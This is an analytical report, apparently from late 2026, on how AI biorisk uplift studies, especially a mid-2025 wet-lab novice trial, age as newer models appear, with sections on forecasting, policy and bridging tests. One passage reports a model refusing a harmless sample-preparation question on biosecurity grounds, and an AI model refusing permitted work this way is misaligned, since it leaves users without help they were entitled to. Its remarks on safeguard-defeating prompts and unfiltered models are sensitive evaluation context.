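Randomized trials were further behind than most other research. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old at publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. This comparison rests on a small part of the literature, since only 84 of the records were randomized trials and 58 of those named a model in the title or abstract. The size of the difference also depends on the statistical method. Trials were 4.6 quarters behind other studies when Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared medians, but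 only 1.6 quarters when they compared means, and the smaller difference was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Half of the trials didn't specify which model version they had tested, so these ages are uncertain.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap in model ability instead of model age, and they looked beyond medicine. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, and used an LLM to identify 18,574 papers that had evaluated LLMs. For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the best model in the paper with the best public model at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 ECI points, and it grew by about 4 points with each publication year.

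Because few papers give a test date, they generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is very sensitive to this assumption. Assuming an earlier test date shrinks the gap, because the paper's model is then compared with weaker rivals. With an assumed delay of a year, the median falls to 3.83 points. Among the 746 usable papers that stated their test date, it was 3.52 points.

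The smaller figure avoids the guesswork, but it comes from an unrepresentative group. Medical papers gave a date far more often than papers about coding. The stated dates also came from papers with readable full text, which were more likely to be from 2023 and 2024. The skew towards older papers probably lowers the median, since the gap was 2.21 points for papers from 2024 and 14.01 for those from 2025 onwards. For recent papers, the typical gap at the time of testing is therefore likely to be larger than 3.52 points, but these data can't show by how much.

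Someone deciding how to use a paper needs the gap at publication more than the gap at testing. Gringras and Salahshoor approximate it well in a check that assumes no delay between testing and publication. Except for the few papers that state their testing dates, this check compares the tested model with the best one available on the day the paper came out. The median gap was 14.84 points.

The table converts these gaps into months using two growth rates. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the frontier grew by 12.5 points a year from March 2023 to April 2026, and Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 14 points a year.

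| Quantity | ECI points | Months at 12.5 points a year | Months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median gap at testing, with mostly assumed dates | 10.45 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Median gap at testing, with stated dates only | 3.52 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Approximate median gap at publication | 14.84 | 14.2 | 12.7 |
| Growth in the first gap per year of publication | 4.07 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

So the typical paper was a little over a year behind when it came out. The wet-lab trial's 6-point gap equals five or six months.

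Converting gaps to months implies that the tested model was older, but some gaps have another cause. In June 2023, OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that was much weaker than GPT-4, which it had released that March. A paper that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo while GPT-4 was the best public model had a gap of 12.63 points, or about 12 months by the formula, even though GPT-3.5 Turbo was the newer model. More than a tenth of the papers have exactly this gap. It arose because the researchers chose a less capable model, perhaps because it was cheaper or free.

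Vague model names add another error. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that an unspecified "ChatGPT" meant GPT-3.5 Turbo in 1,897 papers. They could check the full text of 189 of these for a more specific name. The assumption had made the gap too large in 119 of them and too small in none. Choosing the likely model by date instead lowers the overall median gap to about 9 points, so the error doesn't overturn the result.

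They also estimated that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or LLMs in general instead of the models tested. A reader who sees only such an abstract may not be able to tell how old the evidence is. Iacono recommends putting the model and the date in the sentence that states the result, which would take authors almost no effort.

### Slow research or a choice of old models?

A study can fall behind because researchers begin with an old model or because they take a long time to finish. A team can often choose a newer model without losing much, but shortening a trial may mean giving up participants, tasks or checks.

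Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model is the main problem in medicine. Of the 58 trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% among preprints. GPT-3.5 and plain "ChatGPT" account for much of this, with 2,070 records and a median lag of two years. Among studies of families still receiving new versions, trials were only about two days further behind than the comparison group.

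Developers had usually kept these older models available. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) checked 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 biomedical papers. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of a model that was already unavailable when the paper appeared. Researchers could therefore keep using old models long after better ones came out.

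But that availability doesn't last long. About 42% of the mentions were of a model that the developer had withdrawn by publication or would withdraw within two years. OpenAI plans to withdraw both GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026.

The finding that trials and other studies did not differ for maintained families is weaker than it looks. It rests on 22 trials, half of which named GPT-4. The 95% interval ranges from trials being a month and a half more current than other studies to being more than a month and a half further behind.

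Another problem is that Bin Tareaf and colleagues seem to have dated each model family by its latest version at the time. That would explain why they report a median lag of only one quarter for GPT-4, even though many of the papers came out years after its first release. Their own check is consistent with this, since the lag grew about twice as fast when they assumed that every study had used the earliest version.

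Suppose a trial tested Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, and was published in December 2025. Its real lag would be about 21 months, but it would seem less than two months behind if dated by the newest Claude model at publication, Opus 4.5. Dating studies this way would hide slow research in the same group where Bin Tareaf and colleagues found no sign of it.

Splitting studies by whether the model family was still receiving new versions can also misclassify slow trials. A team might have started a trial in 2023 with a current version of ChatGPT and published in 2025, after OpenAI had stopped updating GPT-3.5. The trial would count as one that chose a discontinued model, even though the model became outdated during the research. Some of the 62% may be trials of this kind.

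The larger audit doesn't show whether most of the gap opened before or after testing. If testing took place six months before publication, most of the median gap already existed by then, but if it took place a year before, most of the gap opened afterwards. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against using these scenarios to measure the effect of publication delays, and they decline to name a cause. To find out when the gap opened, an auditor would need each model's age on the day its trial enrolled the first participant. Many medical trials register a start date, so somebody could probably collect this information for the 58 trials.

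The medical explanation seems to fit trials of dangerous capabilities poorly. When the wet-lab trial began, o3 had been out for 71 days and was within half an ECI point of the best public model, o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3. Hong and colleagues chose models based on their biology benchmark results and added GPT-5 on the day of its release, and the capability gap was zero on the last day of testing.

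The study of programming students also began with the best model of its kind but later fell behind. RAND's report didn't name the models used in its exercise, so we can't say with confidence how current they were.

These examples are few, and the developers' unpublished trials may differ, but the contrast with medicine has a plausible explanation. A safety team usually wants to know what the most capable models make possible, so testing an old model would not serve its purpose. A hospital may have good reasons to study the cheaper or older system its staff use. Safety researchers who prefer open weights for reproducibility are a likely exception, since they may knowingly accept a weaker model.

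Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that trials could specify the newest available model when they register. That would help most safety teams only a little. For Active Site's trial, the lag in December 2026 was 598 days, counted from the release of the best model available on the first day. If participants had started with a model released that day, the lag would still have been 527 days, made up of eight weeks of sessions, six months before publication and almost ten months since.

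## How results about older models enter forecasts and decisions

A result about GPT-5 can affect how people judge a model released a year later. A forecaster may start from the old result when estimating the new model's danger, and an official may take it as proof that no model has crossed a threshold. Researchers planning another trial can use the control arm to predict how well novices will do without AI. The public may also hear the result as a claim about "AI" in general, without the names of the models participants used. The age of the evidence is a bigger problem for some of these uses than for others.

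### What forecasters expected from the wet-lab trial

In August 2025, the last month of the wet-lab trial, Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to get useful predictions from experts and skilled forecasters. FRI then asked 77 people to predict the result before they could know it. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, 30 were experts in biosecurity and 17 were experts in virology. Parry, Williams and colleagues report what happened in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

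The table shows the median forecast in each group for the share of novices who would complete all three central tasks.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At a 27% success rate, about 21 of the 77 people in the LLM arm would have succeeded, but only four did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. Their median forecasts imply a gain of 10 percentage points from LLMs, close to the superforecasters' 8 points. With so few people in each group, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

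FRI also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but answers varied widely, from 0.005% or less among the lowest quarter of forecasters to 1% or more among the highest quarter.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

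The trial may not explain all of this change, because the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions. Their estimates moved much closer together the second time, as one would expect when people learn what others think. A small change is reasonable, since the question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by experts, and a trial of novices has little bearing on either. The forecasters lowered their estimates of the chance that novices could carry out the whole process of building a virus by more.

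### How far the result justified lower estimates for later models

The outbreak question was about 2028, but the trial tested models from mid-2025. METR describes the result as a "mid-2025 snapshot" that led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. Lowering an estimate for 2028 takes a further assumption about how much more helpful models will become by then. It helps to divide the forecast into parts:

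success rate with a later model = success rate without AI × uplift ratio of mid-2025 models × growth in that ratio since

The trial provides fairly good evidence about the success rate without AI, weaker evidence about the uplift ratio, and almost no evidence about growth since the trial. For the three central tasks together, the Bayesian analysis by Hong and colleagues put the uplift ratio at 1.32, with a 95% chance that it lay between 0.69 and 2.35.

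Suppose a forecaster started from the median predictions of 12% and 27%, an uplift ratio of 2.25, and expected the ratio to double by 2028. The forecast for 2028 would have been 12% × 2.25 × 2 = 54%. After the trial, the same method gives 6.6% × 1.32 × 2, or about 17%. The forecaster would be right to cut the forecast sharply, even for models that did not exist during the trial. But 17% is still more than three times the 5.2% that the LLM arm achieved, and uncertainty in the uplift ratio alone gives a range of 9% to 31%.

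So the trial justified lowering an earlier estimate, but not using the trial's own success rate as an estimate for later models, which the forecasters may have come close to doing. When FRI asked what would happen if Active Site repeated the trial with updated models, the median forecast for the LLM arm was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Applying the ratio of 1.32 to the control arm's 6.6% gives almost 9% for the mid-2025 models, so 7% for models a year newer seems low. However, Hong and colleagues chose their analysis after seeing the data, so a forecaster could reasonably give it less weight than the raw counts.

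The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%. This range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how certain the outcome is. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, chance would typically move the result of a 77-person arm by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

Growth may also be uneven. Incorrect DNA sequences suggested by LLMs held back most of the LLM arm, so if a newer model stopped suggesting them, success might rise suddenly after several releases with little change. Hong and colleagues point out that specialized biology tools released since the trial make fewer such errors. They also expect novices to get better at using LLMs, and they warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

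There is weak evidence that more practice would not have changed the result. People in the LLM arm who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the estimate was imprecise, and the amount of text people send a model doesn't measure how well they use it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published eight days after the wet-lab trial, would have moved a forecast in the opposite direction. It found that novices with LLMs did better than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. The study used eight benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks.

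The two studies are compatible, because the second did not require participants to do lab work such as keeping cells alive. Together they suggest that LLMs had already given novices much of the knowledge they lacked, but that novices still found it difficult to put that knowledge into practice. A forecaster who knew only the wet-lab result could easily conclude that LLMs were of little use to novices in biology, and would then be poorly prepared for models that were better at guiding practical work.

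### A milestone that arrived years early

Forecasters overestimated how much LLMs would help novices in the laboratory, but in an earlier FRI study they had underestimated how soon LLMs would do well on a benchmark.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The respondents then considered 13 abilities that LLMs might acquire. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting benchmark on which o3 outscored most individual experts. The median expert thought the annual risk would be 1.5% if an LLM could do that.

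Most respondents did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested the model together. It reached the milestone in the months after the respondents answered, so they had not overlooked a published result. Still, their forecast was already wrong by more than five years when the study came out in July 2025. FRI thought that LLMs had probably reached another of the 13 abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

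This changes how one should read the 0.3%. A forecaster who gives 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if LLMs reach the milestone, must think the milestone fairly unlikely. If p is the probability of reaching it, then

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × risk without the milestone

The last term can't be negative, so p can be at most 20%. This is only a rough guide to what the experts believed, since the two medians may come from different people. But it shows that the overall figure relied on an assumption about AI progress that was out of date when the study appeared. Anyone who quoted 0.3% as the experts' view in late 2025 left out the experts' answer for the situation that had arisen by then.

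FRI does not seem to have published a repeat of the 2025 study with the same questions and respondents. The closest thing to a repeat is the survey about the wet-lab trial, where the median was again 0.3%, although o3 had passed the milestone months before and the new question covered a slightly wider range of outbreaks. The respondents may have been largely different people, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The benchmark could also have seemed less alarming once a model had mastered it without any visible disaster, or the new respondents could have expected safeguards to keep the risk down. Whatever the reason, the earlier conditional forecast was a poor guide to what forecasters would say once the condition came true.

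Explicit calculations make such assumptions easier to update. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* sets out a method for converting capability test results into an estimate of yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and gave their own estimates. The report calls for better underlying evidence, and its numbers will also become outdated. But when a calculation shows which test result it uses, readers can substitute a newer one and see how the estimate changes, whereas updating a survey probability given without a calculation requires asking the forecasters again.

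### Using an old result to clear a new model

Even a careful trial in which novices gained no detectable advantage from frontier models does not by itself show that a newer model gives novices no dangerous help. That conclusion also requires assuming that the newer model is no more helpful than the ones in the trial, which is the point in dispute. Yet people may be most tempted to rely on an old study when arguing that a threshold has not been crossed.

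No developer seems to have publicly used the wet-lab trial to clear a newer model in this way. In the best-documented case, the developer judged that the evidence came too late to settle the question. Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, on 24 February 2026, six days after the wet-lab paper appeared. The announcement describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high.

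Anthropic had therefore supported "an extensive wet-lab trial". It wrote that the results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The announcement doesn't name the trial, but the description and timing fit Active Site's. If so, the last model added to the trial was Claude Opus 4.1, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and 4.6 by the time of the announcement.

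The delay was probably only part of the problem. The trial had so few successes in either arm that its results would have been hard to interpret even if Active Site had published them the next day. A larger trial could have reduced that uncertainty, but it would still have tested models that Anthropic was about to replace.

Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards on its own despite the missing evidence. It had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, the evidence would help convince other developers and governments to act too, but it found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

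Anthropic gave this account while explaining why it was changing its own rules, so it had an interest in presenting the difficulty as a general one. Its claim about timing is correct and easy to check against the release dates. It is harder to know whether better or faster evidence would have persuaded anyone, since Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation.

### A human baseline for later trials

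How well novices do without AI depends much less on which models exist, so an old trial's baseline stays useful for longer. Before the wet-lab trial, experts disagreed widely about this baseline, with the superforecasters putting it at 8% and the virologists at 30%. METR considers the new baseline one of the trial's two main benefits because it would help people interpret a larger future effect, such as an uplift of 15 percentage points.

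An uplift of that size would more than triple the baseline success rate of 6.6%. Researchers can also use the baseline to plan sample sizes. By the wet-lab trial's sample-size formula, a team would need nearly 90 people per arm for a 90% chance of detecting such an effect. Active Site had no comparable trial to draw on when it chose its own sample size.

Baselines for the separate tasks are also useful. Growing cells was much easier for the control arm than the researchers had expected, with 55% succeeding. Hong and colleagues note that this challenges the common view that people can learn such techniques only from a mentor. The high baseline also limits how much improvement a ratio can show. Even a model that enabled every novice to grow cells would raise the success rate by a factor of only 1.8, while the success rate on the three central tasks together could rise fifteenfold.

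No repeat of the trial seems to have appeared, so no later study has used its baseline yet. The closest documented case is a set of forecasting questions from FRI, which asked forecasters to imagine a 2026 trial in which 25% of the LLM arm succeeded and the control arm's success rate was still only 5%. Given that result, the median forecaster would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%.

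Keeping the control arm at 5% is a sensible simplification for a survey question, but it would be risky in an actual trial because the true rate in 2025 could have been anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If 20% of participants in a new LLM arm succeeded, the model might have increased the success rate almost sevenfold or by less than half. The material available online will also have changed since 2025. The 2025 baseline is good enough for planning a new trial, but the trial would still need its own control arm.

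### When the model's name drops out

Old results influence current judgments least deliberately when people restate them in broader terms. A study tests particular models, someone summarizes it as a finding about LLMs, and the next person repeats it as a finding about AI. About half of the abstracts in the large audit of LLM research generalize in this way before any journalist or official reads them.

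In an early example from research on biological weapons, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the studies available that December and concluded that all those comparing LLMs to internet access had found "a non-significant increase in risk due to LLMs". One of them was RAND's red-team exercise, whose models were by then about a year and a half old. RAND had limited its finding to the then-existing generation of models, but the review's summary sentence omits that limit.

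A hurried reader could also misread "non-significant" in the sentence as "LLMs do not increase the risk". RAND's study was too small to show that, even for the models it tested.

Researchers have made alarming generalizations too. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, who predicted that LLMs would put "pandemic-class agents" within reach of many people, including some with little laboratory experience. The study did not compare LLMs with the internet, so it could not show how much the LLMs added. Neither this prediction nor the reassuring sentence names a model, so readers cannot easily tell when either is out of date.

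According to Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, an Oxford University study found that AI often gave wrong health advice. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, pointed out that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time the article was published, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The article mentions a similar problem with a study of AI therapy, whose models included GPT-3 and Claude 3 Haiku.

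The general version of such a claim may still be true. According to Axios, the Oxford study traced most of the bad advice to how users asked their questions, and people don't automatically ask better questions when a new model comes out. But newer models might be better at asking for missing details. Someone would have to test this, and readers who aren't told which models the study used have no reason to check whether anyone has.

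The wet-lab researchers took more care than most by putting "Mid-2025" in their paper's title, where it is hard to omit when citing the paper. Their own announcement, published by Active Site, has a riskier title, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The text specifies mid-2025 models, but anyone who shares only the title and the answer "not significantly" will be making a claim about whatever models are at the frontier that day.

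### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is a review of the science for policymakers, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI abilities change quickly but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

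Bengio and colleagues think the dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is most limited, so they chose to focus on risks at the frontier. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. Uplift studies can narrow this gap, but only slowly.

For uplift, the dilemma is somewhat worse than this description suggests, because the conclusive study of a frontier model may arrive after that model has been superseded, as Anthropic found. Policymakers who waited through a period of exposure would then better understand how people use AI in a laboratory, which is valuable, but they would still lack the evidence they need about the newest model.

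The same delay affects the report. It appeared in February 2026 and drew on evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the final results of the wet-lab trial. By December 2026, all of its evidence was more than a year old. Policymakers can still rely on its account of the dilemma but should check its statements about what models can and cannot do against newer sources.

### Checking a forecast

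A reader can find out fairly quickly how much a forecast of dangerous capabilities depends on old evidence. The table lists four questions and answers them for FRI's forecast of a large outbreak in 2028, as it stood after the forecasters saw the wet-lab result.

| Question | What to look for | FRI's outbreak forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The exact models that participants used, including the best one available on the first day | o3 and its contemporaries, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added late |
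| Which date? | When testing ended, and which period the forecast covers | Testing ended in August 2025, and the forecast is for 2028 |
| Which claim depends on it? | The part of the forecast that would need another source if the study did not exist | How often novices succeed without AI, and how much mid-2025 models helped them |
| What if the result were reversed? | How far the forecast would move | From 0.3% to 0.7%, if a 2026 repeat found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without |

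The last question is the most useful because it shows whether the study's age matters. If a forecaster would give the same probability whatever the trial had found, the forecast doesn't depend on the trial, and it matters little that the trial's models are old. This may have been true of some of the 30 people who kept their estimates unchanged, perhaps because they thought accidents or expert attackers were the main danger.

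If results about newer models would change the forecast a great deal, the reader should look for them before relying on it. The median forecaster would more than double their estimate of the outbreak risk after a clearly positive trial of 2026 models. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, so anyone using FRI's lower figure in December 2026 is in effect assuming that the result would not be clearly positive.

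## Judging whether an old result still holds for a newer model

A study of superseded models can be out of date on one point and reliable on another. Active Site's wet-lab trial may be a poor guide to how much current models help novices, but it is still the best public source on how novices do without them. A reader can split an old study's conclusion into separate claims and identify which ones depend on the model's ability. For those claims, bridging evidence from a quick test on a newer model helps the reader judge whether they still hold.

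### Splitting a conclusion into claims

Conclusions often go further than the measurements behind them. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends that readers of AI safety tests ask what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, as biologists do in journal clubs. For example, a model that can find errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone work out why their own experiment failed, so the claim that it can needs further evidence. Applying an old result to a newer model also requires evidence beyond the original measurement.

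Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a paper from April 2026 which concluded that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its scores are still good evidence about those students and GPT-4o, but the comparison with generative AI in general needs a newer model. The researchers already have the questions and the students' answers, so they could probably update the comparison in a few days.

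Iacono sorts claims into four types by how sensitive they are likely to be to new models. The table applies this sorting to the wet-lab trial. The examples and checks in the last two columns are illustrations and do not come from Iacono.

| Type of claim | Likely sensitivity | Example from the wet-lab trial | What to check on a newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current ability or ranking | High | LLMs did not significantly increase the share of novices who completed the DNA task | Whether it gives correct advice where the old models went wrong |
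| Behavior of a product in use | High | Models without safety filters answered participants' questions | What the public version refuses today |
| Error patterns and their causes | Variable | Models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences | Whether it makes the same errors |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often lower | About 40% of the LLM arm never uploaded an image | Whether the product now prompts people to do so |

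Uplift results are hard to place in this scheme because they depend on both the model and the person using it. A reader who noticed only that a trial had human participants might put its main result in the last row and assume it would age slowly. Readers are less likely to make this mistake if they follow Iacono's advice to ask, for any claim about people, whether the supposed cause depends on the model's ability or the product's design.

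Even findings about attitudes can depend on the model. Hong and colleagues found that between the second and eighth weeks of the wet-lab trial, people in the LLM arm became less convinced that LLMs were helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. This could still hold for newer models if it reflects how novices react to chatbots in general. But if people in the LLM arm lost confidence because the models kept giving them wrong answers, a more accurate model might raise their confidence instead.

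Nobody has validated the sorting, as Iacono acknowledges. It is unclear whether two readers would classify the same claims the same way, or whether the claims marked as sensitive do change sooner. For now, the sorting is a reasonable way to decide what to check first, but it can't be used to determine when a result stops holding.

### How 50 published findings fared

The best evidence so far on how claims about LLMs age comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. The two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited findings and repeated the tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They then compared the fitted value for 30 September 2026 with the original result:

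relative effect = fitted effect in September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou count a finding as expired if the value is 0.2 or less. For example, a 2023 study found that ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5, made up 55% of the works it cited in short literature reviews. If we measure the effect as the share of invented citations, the finding expires once the fitted share falls to 11%. Two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, rarely invented any.

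| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Models miscount letters, miss facts in the middle of long texts and abandon correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Models show social biases, invent names of software packages and give in to prompts designed to defeat their safeguards |
| Persisted | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Models acting as judges favor their own work |

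Most of the findings had expired or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. The verdicts come from trend lines, so a finding can count as expired even if the effect is still strong in some models. Anyone making a decision about a particular model should therefore test that model, whatever the verdict.

These percentages don't measure how likely an uplift result is to be out of date. Queen and Zou chose prominent findings, which may not be typical, and most of those findings describe how a model behaves when researchers test it alone. In an uplift study, people also have to ask for help, understand the answer and use it. A model may stop making an error without its users doing any better, perhaps because they already worked around it or because something else was holding them back.

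The study is still relevant to uplift because most of the 22 findings that expired were failures of ability, such as mistakes in arithmetic. An uplift trial may find no benefit because of the same kind of failure, as partly happened in the DNA task. Findings about preferences seem to last longer, probably because a model doesn't lose a preference simply by becoming more capable. So an old finding of no uplift is more likely to have expired if the models gave wrong answers than if people ignored correct ones.

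### Why null results expire sooner than positive ones

A finding that an older model helped is more likely to hold for a newer model than a finding that it did not help, because a better model will usually help at least as much. A null result does not limit how much a later model could help.

To see when this reasoning works, let s be the success rate with a model and c the success rate in the control arm, so that uplift is s − c. Suppose the newer model is at least as helpful as the old one to the same kind of people on the same task. Then s can't have fallen, and

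new uplift ≥ old uplift − (c now − c in the old trial)

If 30% of participants succeeded with the old model and 10% without it, the uplift was 20 percentage points. As long as the control arm's success rate would still be only 10%, the newer model's uplift must be at least 20 points. If instead 10% had succeeded in both arms, the newer model's uplift could be anywhere from 0 to 90 points, and the old trial would not show where in that range it fell.

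Trials only estimate these rates, so a cautious reader should take the lower end of the confidence interval as the floor. In the wet-lab trial, the lower end was negative for the three central tasks, so the trial sets no useful floor for them. The upper end limits the uplift only for mid-2025 models.

The trial came closest to establishing a minimum uplift on the cell-growing task. Among participants with good attendance, the LLM arm's success rate was 17 percentage points higher, but a simple 95% interval runs from about 2 to 33 points, so the minimum is only about 2 points. Even this is doubtful, because the difference among all participants was not statistically significant.

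*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* provides a better basis for a lower bound on uplift from newer models, since LLMs clearly helped novices with biology tasks done at a computer. But uplift won't necessarily increase as much as a better model's own scores do. On many of the benchmarks, novices with LLMs did worse than the LLMs alone, perhaps partly because the novices relied on them too little.

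### When the floor gives way

The inequality assumes that the newer model is at least as helpful as the old one. Stronger safeguards are the most obvious reason it might not be. A newer model may know more than its predecessor but help less because its developer blocks more questions.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small example. In September 2026, two researchers asked several models a harmless question about preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5 answered and got a mark of 75% from one of the researchers, an expert in the subject. The newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. For this question, a positive result about Opus 5 would have overstated how much its successor helped.

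Safeguards can also change after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests with 542 biology questions that experts sorted by risk. On 29 October 2026, Opus 5.5 answered 37% of the harmless and borderline questions. A week later it answered 57%, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Over roughly the same month, Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80%. The rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had earlier risen from 46% to 74%.

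SecureBio attributes the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to the filters around the models, because the number of requests blocked before they reached the models had changed. The models' underlying ability had probably changed little. A trial of the public product can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if nobody releases a new model.

But strict safeguards on one model do not stop people from using another. In the test on bede.im, two leading open-weight models answered the question that Opus 5.5 had refused, and both scored 85%, higher than Opus 5. The test used one question and one grader, so it is weak evidence of the models' overall quality, but it shows that a user can still get help when the newest closed model refuses. Safeguards also varied in how much they hindered the earlier computer-based study, where about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information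 they needed.

So the floor depends on the kind of access the old trial tested. If participants used a product with its normal filters, new filters can lower the floor. If they used models without filters, as in the wet-lab trial, the result describes what the models could do for someone who had got past the safeguards, and new filters don't change that. A positive result about an open-weight model should last longest, since anyone with a copy can keep using it unchanged.

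Uplift can also shrink because the control arm has improved. In the earlier example, if better online material raises the success rate without the model from 10% to 18%, the minimum uplift falls from 20 points to 12. This could easily happen if researchers defined the control arm as "ordinary internet search", because search engines now include AI summaries. Active Site blocked these summaries, and a new trial that allowed them would compare one kind of AI help with another.

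In this case lower uplift doesn't mean less danger, because at least 30% of people could still succeed with the model and more people could now succeed without it. An official who wants to know how many people could complete a dangerous task should look at the success rate with the best available help. Uplift is the better measure for estimating how much difference releasing one more model would make.

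### Choosing a bridging test

Iacono recommends a "sentinel bridge", a small set of cases that researchers choose in advance and run on a successor model. These should be the cases that could most easily change the conclusion, such as difficult questions, important errors or results close to a threshold. Researchers can set a trigger for repeating the test, such as the release of a major successor or a change in the tools around the model. They should leave the original analysis unchanged and publish the new results as a dated addition.

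The most useful cases to test on the new model are usually the moments when bad advice stopped participants from making progress. Researchers should use the participants' own questions, because an expert who rewrites them will probably add technical terms and leave out irrelevant details, and so test whether the model can help an expert. Before they see the answers, researchers should also write down what would change their minds. For example, they might decide to stop applying the old null result to the new model if it answers at least 80% of the questions correctly.

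The number of test questions needed depends on how rare an important error might be. If a model makes no errors on n independent, representative questions, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is no more than about 3/n. After 20 correct answers, the error rate could still be as high as about 15%, and after 100, about 3%. Asking the same question 100 times is much less informative, because it shows only how consistently the model answers that question.

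Ideally, testers run the old and new models side by side, so that they don't mistake a difference in the test's settings for a difference in ability. But the old model may no longer be available. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) followed up on 15 models about ten weeks after its original tests and found that providers had withdrawn ten. Anyone running an uplift study should therefore save every question and answer, so that later testers can at least compare a new model's answers with the old ones.

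Keeping the same settings can also understate what the newer model can do. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a length limit that suited an older model may cut them off. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* found that, of 11 current models checked on one prompt, eight failed under a tight limit but gave a valid answer under a looser one. A tester who used only the tight limit might have concluded that the old null result still held.

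A good result on a bridging test is weaker evidence than a trial because it doesn't show what people would do with the answers, but it can remove the reason for applying an old null result to a new model. If the new model succeeds where the old one failed, the reader no longer knows whether novices would get significant help, and should say so instead of repeating the old finding. If it fails in the same places, the null result becomes more credible for that part of the task.

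### What the wet-lab transcripts reveal

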